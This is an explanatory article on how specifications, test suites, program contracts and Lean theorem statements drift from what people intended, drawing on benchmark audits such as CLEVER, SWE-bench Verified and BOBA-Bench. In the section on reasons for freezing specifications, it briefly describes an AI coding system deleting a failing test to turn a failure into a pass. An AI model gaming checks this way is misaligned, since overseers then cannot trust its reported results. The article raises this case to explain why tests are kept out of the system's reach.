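# Frozen specifications and lost intent in AI and software systems

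## Intent, specification and automated check

A specification is a written statement of a system's acceptable behaviour, precise enough to check work against. Suppose the whole specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers is that the output is in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The program passes every test of order, and a mathematician could prove that its output is always ordered. But nobody who needed a sorted list would accept it, because the specification leaves out the requirement that the output contain the numbers from the input.

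The specification is harder to repair than it seems. Adding a clause that every number in the output must occur in the input still allows an empty list. Requiring the input and output to contain the same numbers, without counting repeats, allows a program to turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The full condition is that the output is in order and contains each number exactly as many times as the input does. *Specification Engineering*, the report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues of a September 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, gives sorting contracts like this one as an example of a formal and complete specification.

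Experts make the same mistake outside the classroom. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it for any two lists. The correction changed one logical symbol, so that an element is in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists.

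Intent is what the people responsible want a system to do, including what they have not written down, and it can change. Even a request in ordinary language often leaves it unclear. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops the repeated number altogether. Only the person who made the request can say which result is correct.

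### Verification and validation

An automated check is a procedure that a machine runs to accept or reject work against a specification. It is a form of verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification, or the finished system, is what people wanted. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the distinction in two questions, which teaching slides from UC Irvine give as "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

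The word "validation" is also used more loosely, in a way that hides the problem. The longer definition on the same slides, also from Boehm, describes validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with the software requirements. If those requirements are a document and the document is wrong, software can comply with it fully and still be the wrong product. The US National Academies instead define validation as proving that the system meets its operational goals, so the system is compared with the goals themselves rather than with a document about them.

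Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides the work more finely, into four questions. Does the program, running on its particular computer, satisfy the specification? Does the specification satisfy the requirements, given what is true of the surroundings? Did the analysts discover and understand all the relevant requirements? Did they discover and understand all the relevant facts about the surroundings? Easterbrook describes checking the program against the specification as entirely objective and, in principle, possible to automate, provided that the specification is precise enough and the properties of the program and computer are known. A machine can also help compare the specification with the requirements once somebody has written both down formally. A passing check gives no evidence that the analysts talked to the right people or noticed the right facts, which requires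 further investigation.

### Four kinds of frozen specification

A frozen specification is one that people hold fixed while they check work against it. Four kinds recur in software and AI.

| Kind | Fixed text | Work under check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Inputs, each with its expected output | A program | The program gives those outputs on those inputs |
| Program contract | Conditions on a function's inputs and outputs | The function | The conditions held on every run so far or, with a program verifier, hold for all inputs |
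| Theorem statement | A mathematical claim in a formal language | A proof | The claim follows from the axioms |
| Reward or grader | A rule for turning behaviour into a score | The behaviour or answers of an AI system | The behaviour earned that score |

The checks differ greatly in strength. A test suite covers finitely many inputs, while a program verifier proves properties of a program for all inputs. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so a reader who trusts Lean only has to understand the statement being proved. Rewards and graders are the weakest checks. They usually measure a proxy, or stand-in, for a goal that nobody can measure directly, and they return a number rather than a test's pass or fail, so a threshold is used to turn the number into a verdict.

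Specialists disagree about what counts as a specification. Chechik and colleagues report that some participants at the Dagstuhl seminar reserved the word for documents that describe expected behaviour, while others would apply it to nearly every software artefact, including program code. The participants gave up on a definition and agreed to discuss properties instead, such as whether a specification is formal, readable or easy to modify, and what people use it for. Being frozen is a property in this sense. A list of examples or a scoring script becomes a frozen specification once people judge work by it without changing it.

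### Behaviour, specification and intent as sets

To make the relation exact, let P be the set of everything the program does, S everything the specification accepts, and I everything the people responsible would accept. For a sorting program, each member of these sets is a pair of an input and an output, such as ([3, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3]). A program that always returns the empty list produces pairs like ([3, 1, 2], [ ]). All of its pairs are in S under the one-sentence specification, because an empty list is in order. Only ([ ], [ ]) is also in I, because sorting an empty list should return an empty list.

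A successful check shows that P ⊆ S, meaning that the specification accepts everything the program does. People want P ⊆ I. This follows from P ⊆ S if S ⊆ I, that is, if the specification accepts nothing that people would refuse. Running the check does not show that S ⊆ I, because the check does not use I.

A specification is too weak when S contains behaviour outside I, and too strong when I contains behaviour outside S. The same specification can be both. If the sorting example required "strictly increasing" instead of "increasing" order, so that each number had to be larger than the one before, the empty list would still pass, but the correct result for [2, 2] would fail. A specification is vacuous when S contains every possible behaviour, because any system then meets it. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid behaviour and complete if it rejects invalid behaviour,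 so one that is too strong is unsound and one that is too weak is incomplete.

A specification can be too strong and fail a good program, or too weak and pass a bad one. The first fault is easier to notice because the author of the failed program has a reason to complain, whereas a pass gives nobody a reason to look again. Federico Mora of the University of Waterloo described both faults at Dagstuhl for systems in which a machine-learning component proposes programs and an analysis tool filters them.

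Test suites can be described in the same way. A suite of ten tests constrains ten inputs, and for every other input S contains all possible outputs. A program that stores the ten expected answers in a table, and returns nothing for any other input, passes. The verdict is accurate because P ⊆ S holds. A program that never finishes produces no pairs, so P is empty and P ⊆ S holds trivially. A full contract therefore also requires that the program always finishes with an answer.

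A weak specification does not by itself produce a bad program. A competent programmer given the one-sentence sorting specification would write an ordinary sorting routine, because programmers know what sorting is for. P would then lie inside I even though S does not. The behaviours in S but outside I do harm only when P exhibits them, either by accident or because they are the easiest way to pass the check.

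The sets can also diverge over time. If nobody edits the program or the specification, P ⊆ S remains true, but intent can change. Suppose a shop sorts its products by price, with a complete contract and a proof that the program satisfies it. A year later, the manager wants sold-out products at the bottom of the list. The proof is still valid, but the list is no longer what the manager wants. Building a system can also change intent. Easterbrook notes that users who see an early prototype tend to think of many more things they want from it.

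### The world in the argument

A sorting program takes in a list and returns a list, and both specification and intent are about those lists. Most systems are less convenient. People want something to be true in the world, and the machine touches the world only at a few points. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, therefore separate the requirement, a relationship that the customer wants to hold in the world, from the specification, which describes how the machine behaves at its boundary with the world. One line connects them:

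W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows logically from the statements on its left. S is the specification and R is the requirement. W stands for the environment assumptions, which are what the specification assumes about the world outside the system. Jackson and Zave write E for environment instead of W. The lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) use D for domain knowledge and call the line the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

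Jackson and Zave give the example of a zoo turnstile with a coin slot and a lock controlled by a small computer. The requirement R is that nobody enters without paying and anybody who has paid may enter. Coins and entries need not alternate, because a teacher should be able to pay for a whole class before anyone goes in. The computer receives a signal when someone inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway point, and it can send signals to lock and unlock the turnstile. It receives no signal when a visitor enters, so its specification cannot mention entering, even though the zoo's requirement is about who enters.

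Facts about the turnstile close the distance. Pushes and entries alternate, beginning with a push, so the number of entries never exceeds the number of pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier, at least while the lock and unlock signals alternate properly. Hydraulic damping also slows the mechanism: at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. From these facts Jackson and Zave derive a specification that refers only to coins, pushes and the lock:

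- While the barrier is locked and pushes equal coins, the computer must not unlock it.
- When the barrier is unlocked and pushes equal coins, the computer must lock it within 760 milliseconds.
- When the barrier is locked and a coin is in credit, the computer must unlock it within 250 milliseconds.
- While the barrier is unlocked and a coin is in credit, the computer must not lock it.

These conditions, together with a rule that lock and unlock signals alternate, keep the number of pushes from exceeding the number of coins. Entries cannot exceed pushes, so they cannot exceed coins either.

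A turnstile that stays locked forever satisfies the demand that nobody enter without paying, just as the empty list satisfies the demand for order. Only the other half of R rules out such a turnstile. The derived specification, S, is also stronger than R. A visitor who pushed, then dropped in a coin, then entered would have paid before entering, as R demands, but S forbids that sequence. Jackson and Zave regard this strengthening as inevitable, because after a push the computer can neither stop the visitor from entering nor make them pay.

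If the damping wears out and a second visitor can push after 500 milliseconds, a computer that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still satisfies S, but the second visitor gets in free. Jackson and Zave consider waiting within the permitted time the better design, since another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary. The entailment W, S ⊢ R is still valid, but W is now false, so the entailment no longer guarantees R.

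An assumption can also be false from the start. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a car whose controller releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that a faster engine means the driver wants to start. But air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the controller can follow its specification and release the brake when the driver doesn't want to move. Van Lamsweerde argues that when an assumption stops holding, the specifications that depend on it must change, and a written argument from W and S to R helps engineers find them.

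Godfrey and colleagues teach that when R cannot be proved, at least one of three things is wrong: the requirement is unreasonable, the system does too little, or the engineers are assuming too little about the environment. The easiest repair is to add assumptions to W, but the logic does not test whether W is true, so a false assumption can complete the proof.

R may also miss the intent, since somebody had to write it. Jackson and Zave ask whether the zoo's requirement is really about a turnstile, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profits. They decide by choosing which events the requirement may mention, and nobody could prove that choice of scope correct. A computer that passes a check against S will therefore satisfy the customer only if W is true and R captures what the customer wants.

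### Reasons for freezing a specification

Specifications can be wrong in many ways, but people still freeze them, mostly with good reason, rather than correct each fault as soon as someone spots it.

One reason to keep a specification fixed is to make results repeatable. If a program passed in March and fails in June, its developers want to know that the program changed and the tests did not. Proofs require this more strictly, because a proof establishes one exact statement, and any edit to that statement may require a new proof. Fair comparison also depends on a fixed specification, because scores from different tests cannot be used to rank systems. Lahiri credits test-based benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with helping to advance research on code generation.

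Commercial contracts give another reason to freeze a specification. Otherwise, a buyer could keep changing it after delivery to avoid paying, and a supplier could change it to match whatever they delivered. Similarly, whoever is being checked should not be able to rewrite the check. An AI system that writes code and has permission to edit the tests can turn a failure into a pass by deleting the failed test. Freezing the tests beforehand, where the system cannot edit them, prevents this.

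Freezing requirements has drawbacks even where AI plays no part. Easterbrook writes that developers who freeze them early gain a great deal of control over the engineering process, because they can work without worrying about what is happening in the real world, but they risk delivering a product that is useless by the time it is finished. Developers who refuse to write requirements down can respond quickly to new ideas, but their work may never converge on anything useful. Easterbrook advises projects never to treat the problem statement as fixed and to plan for periodic changes to it. This advice is compatible with freezing for a limited time. Repeatability, comparison and contracts justify freezing a specification for the length of an experiment, a competition or a delivery, and somebody else can still correct a check that is kept out of reach of the system under test.

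How much a frozen specification can be trusted depends on three things: what people lose when they turn their intent into a text that a machine can check, what happens when a system being optimised finds behaviours that satisfy the text but that the people who wrote it would reject, and how long a pass remains useful once the world or the goal has changed.

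## How meaning is lost when a requirement is written as a formal specification

### From a request to a contract

A program contract often begins as a sentence in ordinary language, such as "find the number k in this sorted list". That sentence leaves several questions open. If k occurs three times, the answer could be any of three positions. If k does not occur, the program might return a special value or stop with an error. Programmers also differ on whether to number the first position 0 or 1. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) works through a version that settles these questions by asking for the leftmost position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is not in the list.

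Somebody must then decide which inputs to allow and write that decision into the contract's precondition, a promise about the input that the program may rely on. "Sorted" could mean that each number is larger than the one before it, or only that it is at least as large. The list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] is sorted only in the looser sense. The word "leftmost" would be pointless if numbers never repeated, so the looser reading fits the request better.

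The remaining choice is how much the contract's postcondition should require of the answer. Requiring only that the number at the returned position equals k would be easier to prove, but it leaves out the word "leftmost". *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analyses interviews with 29 people who verify software. Five of them said it was difficult to find a specification strong enough to be worth proving and still feasible to prove.

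Write arr[i] for the number at position i, n for the length of the list and pos for the program's answer. A faithful contract is then:

- Precondition: arr[i] ≤ arr[j] whenever 0 ≤ i ≤ j < n.
- Postcondition: either pos = −1 and no number in the list equals k, or 0 ≤ pos < n, arr[pos] = k, and arr[i] ≠ k for every position i before pos.

### Four errors in the same contract

Small changes to these two lines produce each of the main kinds of error. Leaving out the final clause, about positions before pos, removes a condition on the output. For k = 20 in the list above, the right answer is 1, but the contract would then also accept 3. A verifier would certify a program that returns any match rather than the first.

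A vacuous clause can look like a careful distinction between cases. Suppose the postcondition says "if k occurs then arr[pos] = k, or if k does not occur then pos = −1". In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Since k either occurs or does not, one of the two statements always has a false condition and is therefore true. Only one statement needs to be true to satisfy the "or", so any answer meets the postcondition, including position 1,000 in a list of five numbers. Changing "or" to "and" requires both statements to be true, so the answer must satisfy whichever one applies.

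If the specification leaves out the precondition that the list is sorted, the program has to handle unsorted lists too. Binary search, the usual fast method, looks at the middle of the list and discards the half that cannot contain the answer, which works only if the list is sorted. Given [3, 2, 3] and k = 2, a standard version finds the 2 in the middle, moves left in case there is an earlier one, finds a 3 and returns −1. A verifier therefore rejects the program, even though it would have worked for the person who asked for it, who never meant to supply an unsorted list.

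A postcondition can also be too strict. If the author forgets the case pos = −1, the contract rejects the correct answer whenever k is absent, and no program can satisfy it.

Adding a requirement to the postcondition makes the contract stronger, while adding one to the precondition makes it weaker, because the program then has to handle fewer inputs correctly. If the precondition required strictly increasing numbers, a program could return anything for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and still pass. Definitions of soundness and completeness also vary. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts nothing wrong and complete if it accepts everything right, which is the reverse of Lahiri's usage.

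### An audit of 161 human-written specifications

People make these errors often, even in short specifications that other researchers rely on. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks for the proof assistant Lean. Each task has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. An AI system must write its own specification from the English, prove it equivalent to the reference, write a program, and prove that the program satisfies the reference.

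Sosso and colleagues gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, each with tools for searching and running Lean. A system that thought a proof impossible had to explain why, with an argument or a counterexample. The researchers built the audit from Claude's verdicts and inspected them by hand. They found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's authors reviewed every finding and accepted all of them, which is strong confirmation, since the mistakes were in their own benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts did not feed into the audit, blamed the reference in 77 of 81 faulty tasks. (The extra task has a faulty supporting definition instead of a faulty specification.)

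| Error in the reference specification | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The condition for a cipher shifts letters the wrong way, so it describes decryption |
| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | The specification demands that a divisor be positive, so no program can meet it when the caller supplies 0 |
| Missing brackets | 12 | A program that always returns −1 passes |
| Missing condition | 8 | Nothing fixes how often each number occurs, so a program that drops repeats passes |
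| Condition covers impossible cases | 7 | The answer must be minimal even among paths of the wrong length, so no answer qualifies |
| Subtraction or division loses information | 4 | A negative result becomes 0 |
| Reading past the end of a list | 4 | The first letter of an empty text counts as the vowel A |
| Missing special case | 4 | Nothing constrains the result for an empty text |
| Mismatched number types | 3 | A test for even numbers succeeds for every number |
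| Alternative that is always true | 3 | "Or" in place of "and" cancels the demand for the longest item |
| Trivial claim of existence | 2 | An empty list satisfies the claim |
| Excessive restriction | 2 | The tolerance is too tight for a result rounded to two decimals |

The counts add up to 85 because five specifications have two kinds of error. In 48 of the 80, the author seems to have had the right idea but encoded it incorrectly in Lean. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, for example, so 3 − 5 is 0, and one way of looking up an item beyond the end of a list returns a default value instead of an error. The search contract would have the "and" error if it said "the list is sorted and pos is correct" instead of "if the list is sorted, then pos is correct." No program can satisfy the "and" version when the caller provides an unsorted list, because that version requires the list to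 be sorted. In 34 specifications the meaning was wrong or incomplete, and two of those also had encoding errors.

Claude's own specifications had different faults. Sosso and colleagues found only two encoding errors in them, and most of the other faults were missing conditions. Short guidelines on preconditions and special cases cut the number of faulty specifications from ten per run to two.

Errors are not always easy to distinguish from unusual readings. In a task about swapping upper and lower case, the reference requires each output character to have the opposite case from the input character but does not require the same letter, so "abc" could become "XYZ". Sosso and colleagues list this among the 80 errors, though elsewhere in the same work they call it an uncommon but defensible reading. A stricter definition of error would lower the total slightly.

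The models often completed a proof without exposing the error in the specification. Claude wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of the 81 faulty tasks, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi against 24. Such proofs were more common when the error weakened the specification. By a rough classification, Claude completed a proof for 13 of the 17 weakened specifications and 21 of the other 64.

### Equivalence to a reference

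CLEVER's defence against bad specifications is a proof that a new specification is equivalent to the reference. If the reference is wrong, a copy of its error passes and a faithful specification fails. The equivalence statement has another weakness, which does not depend on copying. For a program f, an input x and specifications P and Q, it says:

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

Two specifications, P and Q, count as equivalent here if exactly the same programs meet them on every input. Suppose P requires the leftmost position of k and Q the rightmost, and both mistakenly require one even when k is absent. No program can meet either specification on every input, so both sides of the equivalence are false for every program, and P and Q count as equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences that were true only for this reason. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications on each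 input separately, or requiring a working program for each specification.

The test also rejected good specifications. By its own assessment, which the researchers inspected, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 159 of the 161 tasks, but it proved equivalence for only 67. Faulty references account for most of the difference, but in 13 tasks the reference was sound and followed a different reading of the English. In one of these, the function must return a root of a polynomial, a value at which the polynomial equals zero. The reference allows an approximate root, which is not in the English description, while Claude required an exact one. The function has to return a fraction, and x³ + 2 has no root that is a fraction, so Claude's natural reading was impossible to satisfy.

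Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible interpretation of the 105 tasks where it had not matched the reference specification under the guidelines. Claude produced 290 specifications, but only 15 of them, across 11 tasks, were equivalent to the reference. When a sentence has several defensible meanings, equivalence to one person's formal version mostly measures whether two authors made the same choices.

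### Specifications written by language models

Agarwal and colleagues test what a specification accepts, without using a reference specification. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked AI systems to write a precondition and postcondition for each in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Their evaluator runs each specification on concrete cases, and the specification has to classify all of them correctly. On average, each problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct answers and 55 wrong answers. Many cases come from "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break each other's programs.

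With a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, so these rates probably understate what current models can do. If Agarwal and colleagues had not also tested wrong answers and invalid inputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. So on nearly a fifth of the problems, it wrote a specification that accepted everything it should but also something it should not.

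One of its errors shows that a condition can look plausible but be too weak. The problem asks for the whole numbers in a range to be split into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1, so that no number above 1 divides both. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even. This condition is necessary, because two even numbers share the divisor 2, but not sufficient. For the range 3 to 6, the specification accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 divides both 3 and 6. A correct answer is (3, 4) and (5, 6).

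In another problem, a program must choose four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex defined a formula for comparing two rectangles on this measure but never used it in the postcondition, so any rectangle the sticks could form satisfied the specification.

In one programming problem, the program must find a point that lies in at least n − 1 of n rectangles, and the problem guarantees that such a point exists. The preconditions written by GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both checked the coordinates of each rectangle but omitted this guarantee. They therefore allow an input of three rectangles that do not touch, and no program can find a point that lies in two of those.

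Gemini also wrote a postcondition that rejected correct answers. The task was to count the points with whole-number coordinates inside a set of circles, and Gemini's specification computed the count by building, sorting and merging intervals. For a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and a circle of radius 1 centred at 1, the correct answer is 13, but the specification rejected it. Claude Opus 4.6 used a simpler method, calculating how far up and down the circles reach at each horizontal position, and passed every test. A specification as complicated as a program can also have bugs. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees went further, saying that "specifications are harder to understand than the code".

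The models could often solve the problems they specified badly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and each input had only one correct answer. When asked for an ordinary Python program instead, it solved 153 of them (82%). Writing a faithful specification seems to be a separate and unreliable skill from writing the program. Over three attempts at the whole benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once on 75.6% of the problems but all three times on only 34.8%.

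### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

Lahiri argues that missing specifications now limit verification more than weak proof technology does. A verifier can't check code without a specification. AI tools produce code faster than people can review it, and the code looks right even when it is wrong. Language models could also write specifications, but the user would still have to confirm them. Lahiri therefore wants research to concentrate on producing and validating specifications, starting with partial ones that are easy to produce. Even partial specifications can be useful. In a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight.

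The results from CLEVER support the argument for short programs. In the benchmark's original evaluation, the best systems completed the whole sequence of specification, program and proofs for one of the 161 tasks. Of the 78 tasks that Sosso and colleagues judged sound and feasible, GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct against the reference specification for 72, and Claude did so for 70. Most of the difficulty the benchmark still appeared to have came from its specifications.

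Evidence from larger projects is more mixed. One practitioner told Brugger and colleagues that the bottleneck was getting the user's intent out of somebody's head and into writing, and seven of the 29 practitioners interviewed said that requirements were hard to express formally. But 12 named the proof as one of the hardest parts, and 12 raised the difficulty of maintaining proofs as code changes. These interviews predate the 2026 models, which may have made proofs easier in large systems too, but a benchmark of single functions cannot show whether they have.

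Lahiri's argument should also conclude that people need to check specifications, not just write more of them. Every task in CLEVER had a specification written by people who knew Lean, and half of those specifications were wrong. If language models make specifications plentiful, people who have checked that a specification says what was intended will be scarce.

### Tests that reject correct programs

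Most programmers write down required behaviour as tests rather than contracts, and tests can be too strong or too weak in the same way. In the SWE-bench benchmark, an AI system must fix a real problem in an open-source project and pass tests from that project. Some of these tests were so specific that they rejected correct fixes. Others accepted only one reading of a vague problem description. In 2024 OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three independent reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

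Even this review left many faults. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, which its model o3 did not consistently solve. OpenAI's *為何 SWE-bench Verified 不再衡量前沿程式設計能力* (2026), the Chinese edition of its post on why it was dropping the benchmark, reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that in 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests relied on particular function names that the description did not mention, and in 18.8%, they checked for unrelated features from other changes to the project. OpenAI calls the first kind of test too narrow and the second too wide, but both make the specification too strong, because a programmer could meet every requirement in the description and still fail.

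The audited problems were ones that models often failed, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the rest of the benchmark. That rate amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The audit also left out problems that models seemed to solve, which is where tests that are too weak would show up.

Tests that are too strong also distort comparisons by favoring models that saw the project's original fix during training. Such a model can reproduce the unstated function name, while a model that works out its own correct fix fails. OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had trained on its problems and solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which also takes its tasks from the histories of software projects. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark in a similar way.

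### One author for specification, code and tests

The tests in SWE-bench at least come from someone other than the system that writes the fix. When one author writes the specification, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can enter all three. For example, if an AI system misreads the ambiguous request to remove duplicates, its specification, code and test will all contain the same wrong reading. Every check will pass because the three are consistent with each other, which isn't evidence that the system understood the user.

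Asking the same author to review the specification helps only a little. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed their tests. Separate authors can also make the same mistake. One CLEVER task checks whether a dictionary's keys are all lower case or all upper case. The human-written reference wrongly accepts a key made of digits as either, because changing case doesn't alter digits. GPT-5.4 wrote a specification with the same error and identified it only in a later run, when it also had the task's examples and test cases.

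Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how well coding agents, AI systems that edit and run code on their own, perform when they can rely only on their own checks. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten agents worked through every chain, starting a new conversation for each request but keeping the code from earlier ones. After each request, Cuadron and Gupta ran hidden tests from the projects' developers, and they never showed the agents the results. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all its hidden tests.

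These percentages count different things, so the fall from 95% to 51% is less dramatic than it looks. If each request succeeded independently with probability 0.95, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That is close to the 39% of chains that the agents finished without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The 51% is higher because agents sometimes repaired the damage before the end of the chain.

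A controlled comparison by Cuadron and Gupta gives better evidence that undetected mistakes cause further ones. They gave agents the same request on the developers' own code and on code that contained an agent's unnoticed mistake. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the faulty code. They did almost as well on agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests as on the developers' code, with a difference of less than four points for every model. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

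BOBA-Bench provides less evidence about whether a specification captures what people want. Cuadron and Gupta state that it measures correctness against fixed tests, not user intent. Language models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and no human has yet reviewed them. For all but one model, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour that the request did not concern, which is different from misreading a specification. Some hidden tests may also be too strict, as in SWE-bench. Cuadron and Gupta confirmed that the developers' code passes every test, but this does not rule out overly strict tests, because that code already has whatever function names the tests expect. Their other safeguards are more relevant. Models from three families compared each request with its tests, and two models working from the text alone solved 78% of the requests between them.

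The benchmark shows the value of a check that the agent did not write. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke more tests that had been passing. Review by a second AI system was a poor substitute for the hidden tests. When the ten models reviewed finished code, half of it correct, their verdicts were right 53% of the time.

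## Proofs checked against the wrong theorem statement

### What a proof assistant certifies

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement someone wrote. It can't check whether that statement matches the theorem in the accompanying paper or the question mathematicians have been asking. If it doesn't match, a valid proof establishes a different theorem from the one people wanted proved.

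Buzzard (2026), in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years teaching colleagues to use Lean, writes it like this:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and a reader who glances at it will probably recognise Fermat's theorem. Excluding the case where all three numbers are 0 would not fix it, because 0³ + 5³ = 5³. A correct version must require both a and b to be greater than 0.

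Someone would notice this mistake quickly, because the statement is false and Lean would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an author tries to exclude 0 but reverses the sign and requires a < 0. No natural number is below 0, so the statement is vacuous, and Lean accepts a one-line proof of it. The errors in program contracts followed the same pattern, and the AI systems completed proofs most often where the mistake had weakened the specification.

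Even when a theorem is stated correctly, its proof must compile, and readers cannot always confirm that it does. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted the memory of Buzzard's computer. Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. Programmers can fix such bugs and recheck old proofs, but fixing Lean does not correct a misstated theorem.

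### Meaning hidden in definitions

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only arithmetic, so anyone who knows Lean can judge it by reading one line. Most research mathematics uses concepts that somebody first has to define, and a mistake in a definition changes the meaning of every statement that uses it.

Buzzard's most striking example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. Simple groups are the ones that do not break down into smaller groups, and the classification lists all the finite ones: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof. The theorem's statement takes up about five lines of Lean in an AI-generated library named Tau Ceti, but the file containing it imports more than 250,000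 lines from over 900 other files. About 5,600 of those lines are the definitions that the statement depends on, including those of all the sporadic groups. Most of these groups are missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully.

Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups, and considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that they are right. The proof does test the definitions to some extent. If a wrong definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the list would be missing a simple group, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it.

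Proving the theorem tests whether the definitions leave out any finite simple groups, but it is weaker evidence that they don't include too much. A statement that every finite simple group appears on a list remains true if the list contains extra groups, and becomes trivial if the list contains every group. A separate proof that every listed group is simple would test for extra groups.

Formalizing the statement of a problem can take a lot of work, even without a proof. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture contains no proof, yet it depends on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib.

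### Lean code that proves something else

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with accompanying code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published the code before some of the formal versions were complete.

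One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the corresponding code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive, but somebody who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would think that Lean had checked the conjecture. This matters because OpenAI's release did contain mistakes. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code. For many of the other papers, nobody has yet systematically compared the formal statements with the written ones, though Buzzard has no reason to expect mismatches.

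Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean went much worse. In spring 2026 Meta announced a library of 45,000 verified declarations, including 56% of the target statements in one of the books. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who then read the code. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked through the translation of that book and could not find a statement without a fatal error. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, but had left most of this work to other AI systems. Lean had accepted all 45,000 declarations, but it checks only that each one is valid as written.

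### A correct theorem with a different proof

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation, the automatic translation of mathematics into a formal language. In the easier task, people already have a faithful formal statement, and an AI system uses a written proof as a guide to find any formal proof that Lean accepts. In the harder one, the system must translate the whole text so that the formal lemmas and arguments match the written ones. Success at the easier task is little evidence that the written proof is correct.

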